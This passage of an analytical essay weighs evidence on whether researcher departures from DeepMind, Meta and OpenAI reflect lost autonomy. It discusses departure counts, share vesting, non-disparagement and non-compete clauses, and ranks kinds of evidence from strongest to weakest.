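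Judging whether departures from an AI lab are unusual requires a comparison group, like the one in Kim's study of acquired start-ups. The 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 of them had left DeepMind, which Nolan described as heavy losses. Over five years, that is about 11% a year, close to the rate that SignalFire's figures imply for the lab's recent hires. The loss is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, though it could still be unusual, since long-serving scientists might normally leave more slowly.

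Nolan also cited a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors in the year before July 2026. Some went to work on Gemini, and others to genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion. These reassignments are better evidence about autonomy than the 13 exits, because they concern who chose the researchers' problems. A researcher may have lost a lot of freedom if told to move, for example from chemistry to Gemini, but none if they asked to move.

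### Three, eight or one?

Even the count of departures can be wrong. In late August 2025, news sites reported early departures from Meta's new division. Particle.news' *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Faces Early Churn as New Hires Return to OpenAI* reported that WIRED counted three or more departing researchers, while Business Insider counted eight or more departures, including engineers and a senior product leader.

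Field (2025) checked the reported departures with Meta for The Verge article *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Only one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, whom reports had also counted as leaving the lab, had never started work there. Chaya Nayak, who went to OpenAI, had worked elsewhere in the division.

Verma had completed Meta's onboarding but did not appear for his first day, according to a person quoted in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. He can't have lost autonomy in a job he never started, though he may have heard something that put him off. Agarwal's case is different because he had worked at Meta since April. Meta's distinction between TBD Lab and the larger division matters for autonomy because TBD Lab had privileged access to resources. The Decoder called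 the distinction "PR hair-splitting", which is fair if the question is whether Meta could keep its researchers.

### Shares and rival offers

The date of a departure may depend more on pay than on management. US technology companies often award shares that employees receive over four years, with none until the end of the first year. A researcher who joined Meta in July 2024 and left in August 2025 might seem to have quit over the company's June 2025 reorganization, when she had only been waiting for her first shares. An unhappy colleague who joined six months later might stay until early 2026 for the same reason, and reporters would then attribute that departure to a different event.

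The amount a researcher gives up by leaving helps show how strong their reason was. Meta reportedly offered some recruits as much as $300 million over four years, a figure the company disputes. With equal yearly payments, someone who left after one year would give up $225 million. That would suggest a strong reason to leave, unless a rival had offered to make up the difference.

Rivals also choose whom to pursue. Zeki found that specialists in language models or systems that combine text with images and other data made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so about 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left. The lab therefore probably had more of them at the end of the year, although Zeki called the difference in percentages a loss of expertise.

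The people who left DeepMind did not all go to labs with looser rules. In Zeki's data, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta had reportedly tightened its own publication review, so people who went there were probably not looking mainly for freedom to publish. They may have wanted more chips, a better project or more money.

### What people may say when they leave

A departing researcher's explanation would solve much of this problem if the researcher could speak freely. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage, under which merely admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested shares, which they had already earned and which were probably worth millions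 of dollars.

OpenAI backed down within a week. It told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the agreement was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Even if the exceptions are few, they may matter because senior people are more likely to negotiate mutual agreements.

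Other labs used similar clauses. An Anthropic co-founder said in 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never made vested shares depend on them and was removing them. At Google DeepMind, the dispute over lifetime bans on criticism was still going on in November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said that it did not apply the ban to former employees and had changed its contracts for new hires. Researchers wanted it to change the older contracts too.

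A clause in an exit agreement can discourage criticism even if the company never enforces it. One researcher who had signed such an agreement wrote that money had never affected their decisions, but that they wanted a reputation for keeping their word.

Such a clause can make a friendly farewell almost useless as evidence of why a researcher left. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a clause, half of the researchers who leave over lost autonomy write a friendly farewell, as do 90% of those who leave for other reasons. A friendly farewell would then lower the probability that a researcher left over lost autonomy from 62% to 47%. If a clause raises those shares to 95% and 98%, the same farewell lowers the probability only to 61%.

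Non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, obscure when researchers decided to leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported in 2025 that DeepMind barred some departing staff from working for competitors for months, and some senior researchers for a full year, with pay. "That’s forever in AI," a former employee said. A researcher who resigned in October 2025 and joined a rival in October 2026 could seem to have left because of Google's reorganization that August. Others may have stayed at DeepMind to avoid spending a year away from the field. California generally does not enforce such agreements, so a researcher in Mountain View might leave sooner than an equally unhappy one in London.

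### Better evidence, from strongest to weakest

1. Compute records would be the best evidence if labs published them. They would still need some explanation, because a team may get fewer chips after finishing a large experiment.

2. Written rules and memos come next because they have dates and often identify the person who decides. In August 2025 Field saw a Meta memo that paused hiring throughout the superintelligence division, except for critical jobs. Wang's staff would meet weekly to consider those "on a case by case basis". The memo shows that team leaders could not fill even an urgent vacancy without approval, which is more than anyone could learn from Knight's resignation. It also called the pause temporary and common at Meta, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

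3. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than statements that serve it, and a single statement can contain both. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision about canceling shares, which he said should never have been there. That was embarrassing and is easy to believe. He added that he had not known about it, which protected him and needs other support. LeCun's denial that Wang was directing him is convincing in the same way as Altman's admission.

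4. Reporting lines are easy to check but show only formal authority, so they did not reveal Kavukcuoglu's growing control of Google's models before August 2026.

5. Publication counts are the weakest of the five. A six-month embargo, for example, would reduce the number of papers for the first six months. After that, the delayed papers would start to appear at the old rate, and the count would return to normal while researchers still had to wait half a year to publish each one.
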